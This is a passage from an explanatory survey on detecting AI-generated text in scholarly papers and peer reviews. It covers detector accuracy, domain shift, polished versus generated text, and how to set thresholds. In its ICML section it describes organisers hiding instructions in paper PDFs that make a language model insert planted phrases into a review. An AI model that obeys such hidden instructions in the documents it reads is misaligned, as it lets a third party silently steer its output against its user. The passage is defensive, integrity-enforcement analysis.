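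Current generators leave fewer such clues. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists each read 60 abstracts, some written by humans and others written for the same studies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI-written abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. At those rates, if they sorted 50 of each, only 57% of the abstracts they marked "AI" would be machine-written. A detector could learn very little from such labels. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, cites a similar result for 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

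Some readers do much better. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) describes one informed reader who correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions, half of them written by Claude, without knowing the proportion. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers of physics proposals correctly judged 79% of the AI-written and 72% of the human-written ones. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. Introductions and proposals give a reader more evidence than abstracts do, which may explain part of the difference. Anyone who wants expert labels would first have to test the experts on texts of known origin.

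Language models may be better labellers than most experts. The best AI reviewers in the physics study correctly judged all 32 proposals. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models a single prompt and one text at a time, with no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts across 24 datasets, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of 9,687 human texts. But if a model can judge a new field this well, an editor might as well use it directly. A smaller detector trained on its labels would also learn its mistakes. The main reason to train one would be to save money, which is a weak reason for a journal when GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents.

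Developers can also know every label if they take older human-written papers in the new field and generate a machine-written counterpart to each, like the synthetic mirrors of Emi and Spero. However, the machine-written papers reflect the developers' prompts, and authors may use the same models quite differently.

### Training that separates style from topic

A detector that could ignore subject matter would not need labels from every new field. One approach is contrastive training, which adjusts an encoder so that texts of the same class get similar lists of numbers and texts of different classes get dissimilar ones. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) points out a common flaw in this approach. If each author in the training data writes about a different topic, the encoder can group texts by topic and seem to have learned style.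 The paper proposes having a model reconstruct the original text from a paraphrase instead. The paraphrase already supplies the content, so the model still needs only the style.

Zhen Yin and Shenghua Wang apply contrastive training to scholarly papers in *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration*. Their detector, Sci-SpanDet, marks the stretches of a paper that a machine reworded. Because a methods section reads differently from a discussion, the detector takes account of where each paragraph stands. It represents a paragraph as a weighted sum:

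$$h = \omega_{\text{cur}}\,h_{\text{cur}} + \omega_{\text{ctx}}\,(h_{\text{prev}} + h_{\text{next}}) + \omega_{\text{sec}}\,h_{\text{sec}}$$

The terms stand for the paragraph itself, its two neighbours and its section, and the three weights add up to 1. The best results came with about 0.75 on the paragraph and 0.15 on the neighbours, leaving 0.10 for the section. A further network passes information between paragraphs of the same section. The contrastive loss for paragraph $i$ is

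$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_j^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is a paragraph from the same kind of section and the same source (human or machine), and each $h_j^{-}$ differs in section or source. The constant $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest mismatches count. The matching paragraph can come from a paper on any subject, so grouping paragraphs by topic does little to reduce the loss.

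Yin and Wang trained and tested Sci-SpanDet on a dataset of 100,000 samples, in which GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and LLaMA models had polished, paraphrased or rewritten human scientific text. These are the F1 scores for AI text, in percent:

| Detector | Average | Across eight disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 55.5 | 51.9 in medicine, 51.5 in economics |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 71.9 | Above 68 in all |
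| SeqXGPT | 73.4 | 71.0 in medicine, 73.9 in information science |
| PTD | 75.0 | 75.6 in fundamental science, 75.1 in engineering |
| Sci-SpanDet | 80.2 | 79.5 (philosophy) to 81.4 (fundamental science) |

Sci-SpanDet scored 5 to 7 points higher on average than SeqXGPT and PTD, which also look for machine-written stretches within a text. Its scores hardly varied by discipline, but all eight disciplines belong to one dataset, and Yin and Wang describe no test that leaves a discipline out of training. Their results therefore don't show how well it would work on a new discipline.

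It is also unclear how much separating style from topic helped. Removing the contrastive training lowered F1 from 80.2 to 79.1, and removing the whole style module lowered it to 77.9, still well above every baseline. In their introduction, Yin and Wang also say that domain-adversarial training and an information bottleneck reduce dependence on topic, but the total loss they give has no term for either.

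*WaveDetect* (2026) tests detection on unfamiliar topics. It treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a signal and uses a wavelet transform to measure how they fluctuate at different scales, ignoring the words themselves. Its average AUROC on new topics was 0.956, while RoBERTa and RADAR averaged about 0.42, worse than guessing. Other zero-shot methods did well on medical text but much worse on legal text. A user might still have to recalibrate WaveDetect for each new field.

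*DEER* (2025) keeps the clues specific to each domain but puts them in separate modules from the general ones, and it trains a router to choose between modules for each text. Its F1 on unfamiliar domains was 2.92% higher on average than that of earlier detectors, a modest gain given the added complexity.

### Adapting to a pool of submissions

The remedies so far produce a detector that stays fixed until someone retrains it. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) instead retrain the detector on the unlabelled texts it has to judge. They reason that many machine-written texts in a large pool resemble one another because they come from the same few generators, and that a detector cannot use this resemblance if it scores each text alone.

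They use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. Let $H$ be a set of known human texts and $U$ the pool. The method looks for the detector $f$ that accepts as few texts in the pool as possible while still accepting all the known human ones:

$$\min_f\ P_U(f(x)=\text{human}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_H(f(x)=\text{human}) = 1$$

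Suppose the pool contains 700 human and 300 machine abstracts. If its human abstracts are of the same kind as those in $H$, a detector that accepts everything in $H$ will also accept all 700. The fewest it can accept is therefore 700, which happens only if it rejects every machine abstract. Minimizing the number it accepts thus separates the two groups without labels for any of the 1,000 abstracts.

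The program estimates what share of the pool is human-written, sets aside that share of the pool by picking the most human-looking texts, and trains the classifier to treat the rest as machine-written. It then repeats these steps. The method assumes that some classifier can separate human from machine text almost perfectly, and that the texts with the highest human scores really are human-written.

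The method also assumes that the known human texts represent the human texts in the pool, which can be false in a new field. Suppose $H$ contains only physics abstracts, and economists wrote 200 of the 700 human abstracts in the pool. A detector could reject those 200 and still accept everything in $H$. It would then accept only 500 texts, so the method would prefer it to the correct detector. Like recalibration, this version needs human text from the new field.

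Ren and colleagues also use a version with machine text as the known class, which generators can supply in any field, and another that adds labelled examples of both classes from the old domain. Most of their tests use single sentences from arXiv abstracts and a threshold of 0.5. The table compares an ordinary fine-tuned detector with one adapted by positive-unlabelled learning:

| Test | Measure | Fixed | Adapted |
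|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text reworded to evade detection, third round | Machine text caught | 49.2% | 99% |
| Human writing of 2020, fixed detector trained on 2010 | Human text accepted | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| RAID, from books to abstracts | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| RAID, from books to abstracts | Human text accepted | 24% | 67% |
| RAID, from abstracts to news | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| RAID, from abstracts to news | Human text accepted | 13% | 14% |

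Adaptation works very well against new generators and deliberate evasion. A fixed detector trained on text by Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, while the adapted detectors came close to or beat one trained on the new generator's own text. The detector Pangram had the same problem in March 2026, when it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. A new version released in May did markedly better.

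The results for new domains are much worse. Across five changes of domain in RAID, the adapted detector wrongly flagged 33% to 87% of human texts. The higher AUROC means recalibration could correct some of these errors. The design probably added to them, because the unlabelled pool combined machine text from the new domain with human text from the old one. The detector could do well in training by telling the domains apart, and would then reject human text from the new one.

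A conference with thousands of submissions could supply a suitable pool more easily than a journal that receives a few papers a week. In either case, the verdict on a paper would depend partly on what other people submitted, so the same paper could pass one year and fail the next, which would be hard to defend to its author. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could submit texts designed to skew the adaptation.

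### The shrinking supply of known human text

Recalibration, labelled training and most forms of adaptation need text known to be written by people. Developers usually get it by using only text from before ChatGPT's release. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses more than 370,000 human texts from eight domains, including academic writing, all from before November 2022. Newer text can't be added to such collections, so they resemble current writing less each year.

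Ren and colleagues estimated the effect by acting as if language models had arrived just after 2010. They trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. The mixture estimate, trained the same way, gave a machine-written share of 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years. If an editor sets a threshold today using papers from 2021, it may also flag more human authors than intended, and the editor has no recent human papers to check it against.

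A large and varied training set may slow this decline. Pangram's estimate of machine writing on arXiv in 2025 was close to the adapted detector's. The fixed detectors of Ren and colleagues showed an increase since 2020 more than three times as large. Nobody knows the true share, so the agreement is only suggestive. The adapted detector in this test, which used machine text as its known class, was also worse than the fixed one at catching machine text.

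Older text can also contain AI writing. Desai and colleagues had to discard web texts from before 2022 to which someone had later added AI-written summaries. With recent text, a detector's apparent errors are hard to confirm. Of 812 new articles that Pangram classified as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI-written, and either detector could be right.

Developers can pay people to write new text and try to ensure they use no AI. Ren and colleagues expect this to be expensive and warn that writing for pay differs from ordinary writing. For scholarly papers, the writers would also have to be researchers in the field with results to report. A speciality that began after 2022 has no older papers to use instead.

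## Can a detector tell edited text from generated text?

Many venues let authors polish their prose with a language model but forbid them to generate the text with one. A detector used to enforce this rule has to distinguish AI-polished text from AI-generated text, even though much of the wording in both comes from a model.

Here is an invented sentence by a physicist writing in a second language, with three things a language model might do to it:

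| Version | Sentence | Words already in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The films cracks when we cool them too fast, what we think is because of strain. | 16 of 16 |
| Proofread | The films crack when we cool them too fast, which we think is because of strain. | 14 of 16 |
| Rewritten | Rapid cooling leads to cracking in the films, which we attribute to strain. | 4 of 13 |
| Generated from the outline "films crack on cooling; strain" | Our results highlight strain as a key driver of film cracking during cooling, underscoring the need for careful thermal control. | 3 of 20 |

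The rewritten sentence keeps the physicist's claim but puts it in the model's words. The generated sentence omits that the cooling must be fast, presents a guess as a result and adds advice that the physicist never gave. A rule that allows only polishing would permit the rewritten sentence and forbid the generated one, even though the rewritten sentence is closer in wording to the generated one than to the draft.

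### Why two classes are not enough

The developer of a two-class detector has to decide what to do with rewritten text. Labeling it as machine text teaches the detector to flag authors who followed the rule. If the developer labels it as human, the detector has to accept smooth, model-chosen phrasing in rewritten text but flag the same phrasing in generated text. If the developer leaves it out of training, its score will depend on which class it resembles more.

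When a detector has only two classes, human and machine, a score of 0.5 means that the evidence for each is evenly balanced, not that a model wrote half the words. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier, two-class version of Pangram on texts that a model had polished to increasing degrees, and nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. On their own test set, they used two thresholds to add a middle class for edited text, but Pangram's F1 for that class was only 0.43.

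### Measuring how much a model changed

EditLens, the model that Pangram used to classify the ICLR reviews, estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. Thai and colleagues designed it for text in which the human's and the model's contributions can't be separated. When a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence, so it makes little sense to label each word as human or machine, as one could if they had written separate paragraphs.

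During training, the developers have both the human original $x$ and the edited version $y$. They turn each into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers, and compute the cosine distance $s$ between them. The distance is 0 for identical texts. They then rescale it:

$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le 0.03 \\ \dfrac{s-0.03}{0.12} & 0.03 < s < 0.15 \\ 1 & s \ge 0.15 \end{cases}$$

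Thai and colleagues treat text with a distance below 0.03 as human because the edits are so small. They chose 0.15 as the value that best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had generated from scratch. A distance of 0.06 thus becomes a score of 0.25. A second version of EditLens uses the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original.

To check the measure, three experienced readers judged which of two edited versions of a text a model had changed more. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.67 with the cosine distance counted as a fourth judge and ties ignored.

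An editor never has the original, so EditLens has to predict $\tilde{s}$ from $y$ alone. Thai and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 60,000 texts, using three generators and a varied set of editing instructions. The best version sorts a text into four levels of editing and averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities. These are the results for sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated:

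| Detector | Macro-F1 | F1 for edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.501 | 0.374 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.568 | 0.610 |
| Pangram, two-class version | 0.695 | 0.432 |
| GPTZero | 0.727 | 0.509 |
| EditLens | 0.904 | 0.868 |

EditLens had an advantage here because its developers made the training and test texts the same way. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.866 on emails, which its training data didn't include, and to 0.850 on text from a generator not used in training. The training texts were stories, news, educational web pages, and reviews of products and places, so neither figure measures how well it works on scholarly papers.

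Other tests suggest that EditLens responds to a model's involvement rather than to editing in general. One round of AI editing raised the scores of human texts by 0.38 on average but lowered those of machine texts by 0.05. When human experts edited machine texts, the score fell in 88.9% of cases. Among the commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

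But EditLens measures distance from a draft it has never seen. The best it can do is estimate the average change among training texts that look like $y$:

$$f^{*}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid y]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true amount of change. An author who writes the rewritten sentence about the films unaided gets the same score as one who needed a model to produce it. Because a distance above 0.15 counts as full generation, a thorough rewrite can get the top score even if every claim is the author's own.

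A single score also does not show where the editing took place. *MixDetect* (2026) separates scope, how much of the text a model edited, from intensity, how heavily it edited there, and multiplies them to get an overall score. A paper that a model lightly edited across 80% of its text (0.8 × 0.25) and one in which it completely rewrote 20% (0.2 × 1) both score 0.2. A venue might allow the first and want to question the author about the second. The overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94).

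AI editing may leave a less distinctive trace than generation, as the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests. Some words still indicate AI editing. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional human editing also changed detectors' outputs on academic papers written by non-native speakers, although the study had no AI-generated texts for comparison.

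### Labels for every word

Some researchers have tried to identify exactly which words came from a machine. Chamezopoulos and colleagues' DAGPap24 competition used 30,000 articles from Elsevier's ScienceDirect. The organisers altered about a quarter of the text, in stretches of 2,500 to 4,000 characters. For each stretch, they used a program to swap about 75% of the eligible words for random synonyms, a small language model to summarise the passage, or ChatGPT to paraphrase it. Entrants had to label every word.

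The organisers' SciBERT detector had a macro-F1 of 87%. Twelve of the 28 teams beat it, and the top four exceeded 99%. A team that had scored 89.8% reached 99.5% after the contest by fixing an error in how its program split the text into tokens.

These scores are weak evidence of how well detectors recognise polished text. Replacing words with random synonyms produces something like the tortured phrases of older fake papers, which are easy to spot. The organisers also labelled each altered passage as a block, so a word that ChatGPT had kept from the original still counted as machine-written. The test articles came from the same scientific domains as the training articles, so DAGPap24 has no out-of-domain result. The organisers take the high scores as a sign that representative data is hard to build.

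Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a finer rule in *HACo-Det*. They took 11,200 human texts, including papers from DAGPap24, and had language models paraphrase several passages in each. A word in a paraphrased passage kept its human label if it appeared in the original. In the rewritten sentence about the films, "the", "films", "we" and "strain" would count as human and the other nine words as machine-written. These labels are a reasonable record of who chose the words, but they don't show who supplied the claim, which someone enforcing a polishing rule needs to know.

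The best detector was a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the zero-shot methods, had an F1 of 0.50 for words, when random labels would score 0.43. These are DeBERTa's results:

| Test | F1, words | F1, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain, all four domains | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| Out-of-domain, stories | 0.830 | 0.904 |
| Out-of-domain, news | 0.826 | 0.964 |
| Out-of-domain, Wikipedia | 0.800 | 0.935 |
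| Out-of-domain, scientific papers | 0.776 | 0.920 |

Su and colleagues trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, according to their table caption, but their text describes training on one domain and testing on the others. If the caption is right, word-level F1 on papers was 0.055 below the in-domain average. Some of that gap may arise because papers are harder to label regardless of the training domain.

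DeBERTa's performance fell modestly on papers, but it transferred poorly between HACo-Det and another dataset whose builders had mixed human and machine text differently. The second weakness matters more because a conference can't know how its authors used their tools. On familiar domains, DeBERTa estimated the machine-written share of a whole document well, with an average error of 1.8 percentage points, because errors on single words partly cancel out.

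### Peer reviews as a test case

Peer reviews make a good test because many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to generate one. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) assembled 788,984 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, half written by people and half by five language models. They tested 18 open detectors and one of their own, Anchor. Anchor has a language model review the same paper and flags a submitted review that is too similar to the model's.

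They also had a model edit human reviews from ICLR 2021 at four levels. The table gives the share of reviews flagged at thresholds that aim to flag 0.1% or 1% of human reviews, with fully generated reviews by GPT-4o for comparison:

| Review | Anchor, 0.1% | Binoculars, 0.1% | Anchor, 1% | Binoculars, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum editing | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Moderate editing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
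| Extensive editing | 1.9% | 2.5% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Maximum editing | 60.8% | 9.2% | 82.3% | 26.4% |
| Fully generated | 63.5% | 17.1% | 88.8% | 45.2% |

Binoculars, the best of the 18 detectors, rarely flags edited reviews at the strict threshold, but it misses five of every six generated ones. Anchor's dividing line is much sharper, but it falls between "extensive" and "maximum" editing. Whether it should fall there depends on how much of the reviewer's content remains after the heaviest edit.

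Commercial detectors catch far more generated reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two of them on a dataset of 50,156 reviews. They started with human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and produced versions with graded amounts of AI help. For the polished reviews, the model received only the human review and an instruction to preserve its content. Saha and colleagues discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. On the harder part of the dataset, with five generators and varied prompts, the detectors labelled these shares "AI":

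| Review | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Human, AI-polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Expanded by a model from a human review's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Generated from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| Generated with added reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |

Saha and colleagues counted the commercial detectors' "Mixed" label as human here, so 3.1% and 3.4% are the shares of permitted reviews that the detectors classified as outright AI text. The rate varied with the model that polished the review. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model.

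A detector that wrongly flags 3% of AI-polished reviews could be tolerable at one conference and useless at another, depending on how many reviews are fully generated. Suppose a conference receives 75,000 reviews, of which 30,000 are AI-polished. Pangram would wrongly flag about 930 of them. If another 15,000 reviews are fully generated, it would correctly flag about 14,700 of those, and 6% of all flags would be false. If only 1,500 are fully generated, 39% would be false.

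Other kinds of permitted help, except Grammarly, gave similar error rates. Saha and colleagues translated reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, to imitate reviewers who write in their own language. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results "AI" in every test, and 4.5% in one. When the researchers added requests such as "use short sentences" to the polishing instruction, Pangram labelled 2.4% of the results "AI". They also accepted all of Grammarly's suggested corrections in 100 reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of these "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI".

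A reviewer can also break a polishing rule unintentionally. If the reviewer attaches the paper, leaves out the instruction to preserve content or sets a generous word limit, the model tends to add new points. In one example, the "polished" review includes a request for more detailed ablation studies (tests that remove parts of a system one at a time), which the quoted draft doesn't mention. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". Reviewers who try to avoid detection by disguising polished text may make it more likely to be flagged. After a tool that disguises machine text reworded the polished reviews, GPTZero's false positive rate on them rose from 3% to 66%.

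### Writing up a reviewer's notes

The two research teams disagree about whether the common practice of having a model expand notes into a review is acceptable. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write reviews from bullet points summarising human reviews, and suggest this could be legitimate because the ideas come from a person. Anchor flagged only 5.8% of these reviews at its strictest threshold. Saha and colleagues count expansion from key points as a violation. They also gave their model the paper, and it turned notes averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679, so it had to supply much of the detail. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed".

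Pangram estimated that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues argue that this figure may include many reviews with substantial human input. Mislabeled AI-polished reviews cannot explain much of it, because even if every reviewer had used AI to polish their review, an error rate of 3% would account for only 3 of the 21 points. Reviews that AI expanded from a reviewer's notes could account for far more, but nobody knows how many there were.

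### Can the reviewed paper help?

A detector of AI-written reviews can use the paper under review, which might show whether the points in a review are the reviewer's own. Saha and colleagues compared each review with 45 machine-written reviews of the same paper. Their classifier still flagged 4.0% to 8.2% of polished reviews and 2% to 4% of purely human ones, depending on the measure of similarity. When they gave Fast-DetectGPT the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, it caught slightly more generated reviews, but the share of polished reviews it flagged rose from 4.6% to 9.5%.

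*Sem-Detect* (2026) takes the idea further by comparing individual claims. Different language models tend to make the same points about a paper, while human reviewers make more varied ones, and polishing a review leaves its points in place. The method misclassified fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished reviews as AI-generated, about the same rate as Pangram's on a different dataset. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) also separates a text's creator from its editor. It uses the structure of the argument to infer the creator and features of short stretches of text to infer the editor.

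Training a detector on reviews helps, but the detector makes more errors on text from models missing from its training data. A RoBERTa detector that Saha and colleagues trained on their dataset flagged nearly every generated review as generated, along with 1.4% of polished ones. When they left Qwen out of training, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen polished. When they left out Llama, it missed 8% to 14% of the reviews Llama wrote.

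A stricter threshold does not solve the problem either. The two-class detectors in *SnapJudge* flagged nearly all the generated reviews in this dataset and no human ones, but they also often flagged polished reviews. Raising the threshold enough to avoid flagging polished reviews made the detection rate for generated ones collapse.

### What ICML did about its reviewers

For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, except for incidental use in tools such as spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or outline the review.

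The conference punished only breaches of Policy A, and it did not use a general text detector. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper. A human reader would not see them, but a language model given the file would usually include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. People then checked every review that contained the phrases.

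They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in return for submitting. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000.

Finding a planted phrase in a review is much stronger evidence than a score for prose style, but it shows only that someone gave the paper to a model and used the output. A reviewer who pasted in only their own draft for polishing would escape detection, as would one who noticed the phrases and deleted them. The method would be less useful under Policy B, which lets reviewers give the paper to a model, because a planted phrase could then come from forbidden generation or from polishing in the same session.

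### Which rules can current detectors support?

Detectors are most useful for enforcing a rule against fully generated reviews when they only have to distinguish them from reviews written without AI. Pangram 3.0 did not label any human-written review "AI" or "Mixed", and it caught at least 97% of the generated ones. But the human reviews were public and may have been in its training data, so its false positive rate on unseen reviews could be higher.

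A complete ban on language models is harder to enforce evenly. Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews "Human", so most reviewers who broke the ban only by polishing would go unnoticed. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of polished reviews "Human", but it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. That is right if a conference would punish people on a detector's score alone. A "high" score can still help conferences choose which reviews to check by hand, since Pangram flags generated reviews about 30 times as often as polished ones. ICLR's rule on disclosure and responsibility depends less on telling polished text from generated text, because a false claim or an invented reference breaks the rule whether a person or an AI wrote it.

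The error rate for reviews does not apply directly to papers. The reviews averaged about 350 words and mostly fit in one window, whereas a paper has many. If 3.1% of polished windows were wrongly flagged independently of one another, the chance that more than half of a 20-window paper would be flagged is less than 1 in 100 billion. But one author's style runs through the whole paper, so the errors are probably correlated, and Saha and colleagues have no data on how strongly. The NeurIPS chairs ran their own editing tests on papers partly for this reason.

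No current detector can reliably enforce a rule about judgement, such as ICML's Policy B. A reviewer who asks a model for a paper's weaknesses breaks the rule, even if they write the review by hand and the wording is human. The rule does allow a reviewer to find the weaknesses alone and have a model rewrite the review, which produces machine wording.

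## How should a detector be tested before it is used on submissions?

The error rates that a detector's maker publishes come from texts the maker chose. To learn how the detector will do on submissions, an editor has to run it on papers of known origin that resemble them. A test could go like this:

1. Collect papers that people wrote before 2022 in the same field, genre and file format, and split them at random into two sets.
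2. Run the detector on the first set exactly as it will run on submissions, and choose the threshold that keeps false positives within a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.
3. Apply that threshold to the second set and count the human papers flagged, overall and for each group of authors.
4. Apply the same threshold to machine-written papers from the same field, made with current generators, and count how many it catches.
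5. Repeat the test when the detector changes or a major new generator comes out.

The editor needs the second set because a threshold tuned on one set of papers will look better on those papers than on new ones. If a commercial detector returns only a label, its maker has already chosen the threshold, and the editor can skip the second step.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Imagine a conference with 10,000 submissions, 2,000 of them AI-generated, that has to choose between two invented detectors:

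| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine papers caught, of 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,408 |
| Human papers flagged, of 8,000 | 400 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The detectors have the same accuracy, and the one that would wrongly accuse 400 authors has the higher macro-F1. Both measures count a missed machine-written paper and a false accusation as equally bad.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts in the test, as the linguist Emily Bender points out in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026). She objects to Pangram's habit of publishing case studies that report only one kind of error. One covers 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, of which the detector missed two, and another covers only human essays, so neither error rate means much without the other.

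Ranking detectors by AUROC can also favor the wrong one. Shen and colleagues tested several detectors on student theses and paper abstracts. The one trained on MIRAGE had a higher AUROC than the one trained on peer reviews (0.920 against 0.785), but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught far fewer machine-written texts (4.2% against 34.0%). AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no editor would use because they would flag half of all human authors.

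An editor also can't use the same threshold for every detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false positive rates for uncalibrated detectors on the human-written texts in RAID, a general benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of these texts, RADAR flagged 3.48% and Binoculars flagged none.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose what they call a policy cap. The user first decides what false positive rate is tolerable, then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet it, and only then compares how much machine text the detectors catch. They also report results at the threshold that maximises Youden's $J$:

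$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

This is a poor rule for a conference. It would allow the false positive rate to rise by five percentage points if the detection rate rose by six, which in the example means 400 more false accusations to catch 120 more papers.

### How many of the flags are wrong?

A false positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that a flagged author has a 0.1% chance of being innocent. That chance also depends on the share $\pi$ of submissions that are AI-generated. With a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$,

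$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}$$

If the detector catches 90% of the AI-generated papers, the results for 10,000 submissions are:

| AI-generated submissions | False positive rate | Machine papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,800 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 5% |
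| 200 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |

The second row could describe a detector that worked well in the field it was tuned for and was then used in an unfamiliar field with the same threshold. A fifth is close to what Elazar and Antoniak estimated for computer science in 2025. A journal in a field where few authors use generators is closer to the last two rows, where a noticeable share of even a good detector's flags are wrong.

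A low detection rate also increases the share of accusations that are false. The MIRAGE detector, which catches 4.2% of machine-written text at a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 84 of the 2,000 machine-written papers and 80 of the 8,000 human-written ones. Nearly half of the flagged papers would be human-written, even though the conference had kept to its limit on false positives.

### From windows to papers

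These calculations assume a false positive rate for whole papers. Many detectors score windows, and a long paper gives them many chances to err. If each human-written window has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one flag in a paper of 40 windows is

$$1 - 0.999^{40} = 3.9\%$$

provided that the errors are independent. Among 8,000 human papers, about 314 would then contain a flagged window.

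In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same author's writing habits appear in all 40 windows. Suppose false flags occur only for one author in a hundred, and each of that author's windows has a 10% chance of one. The average over all windows is still 0.1%. In the most extreme case, the detector flags either every window of a human-written paper or none.

| How the errors fall | Human papers with at least one flagged window, of 8,000 | Human papers with more than half of their windows flagged |
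|---|---|---|
| Independently | 314 | 0 |
| On one author in a hundred | 79 | 0 |
| On whole papers | 8 | 8 |

Correlation therefore makes a rule that reacts to any flagged window less harmful than the simple formula suggests. A rule that requires most windows to be flagged becomes more harmful, because independent errors would almost never add up to a majority. Correlation also means that the same people are flagged again with their next paper. In the second row, an affected author has a 98.5% chance of a flagged window in each submission.

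Pangram 4 makes independence even less likely. According to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), the model cuts a document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, labels each token, and then fits the labels into one consistent sequence. A passage can therefore get a different label when tested alone than when tested within its document, which Pangram lists among the model's limitations. The essayist Freddie deBoer describes such a case in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's Brittle*. Pangram labeled one section of his essay 100% AI-written and the whole essay, about 5,000 words long, 100% human-written, both with high confidence. He says he wrote all of it himself.

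No formula converts a detector's error rate on single windows of text into its error rate on whole papers. Editors have to run whole papers through the detector and count errors in the score that will trigger a decision. If they later paste in single suspicious paragraphs, the test doesn't cover that use.

### The rule of three

A detector that flags none of the human papers in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ independent papers is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

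$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

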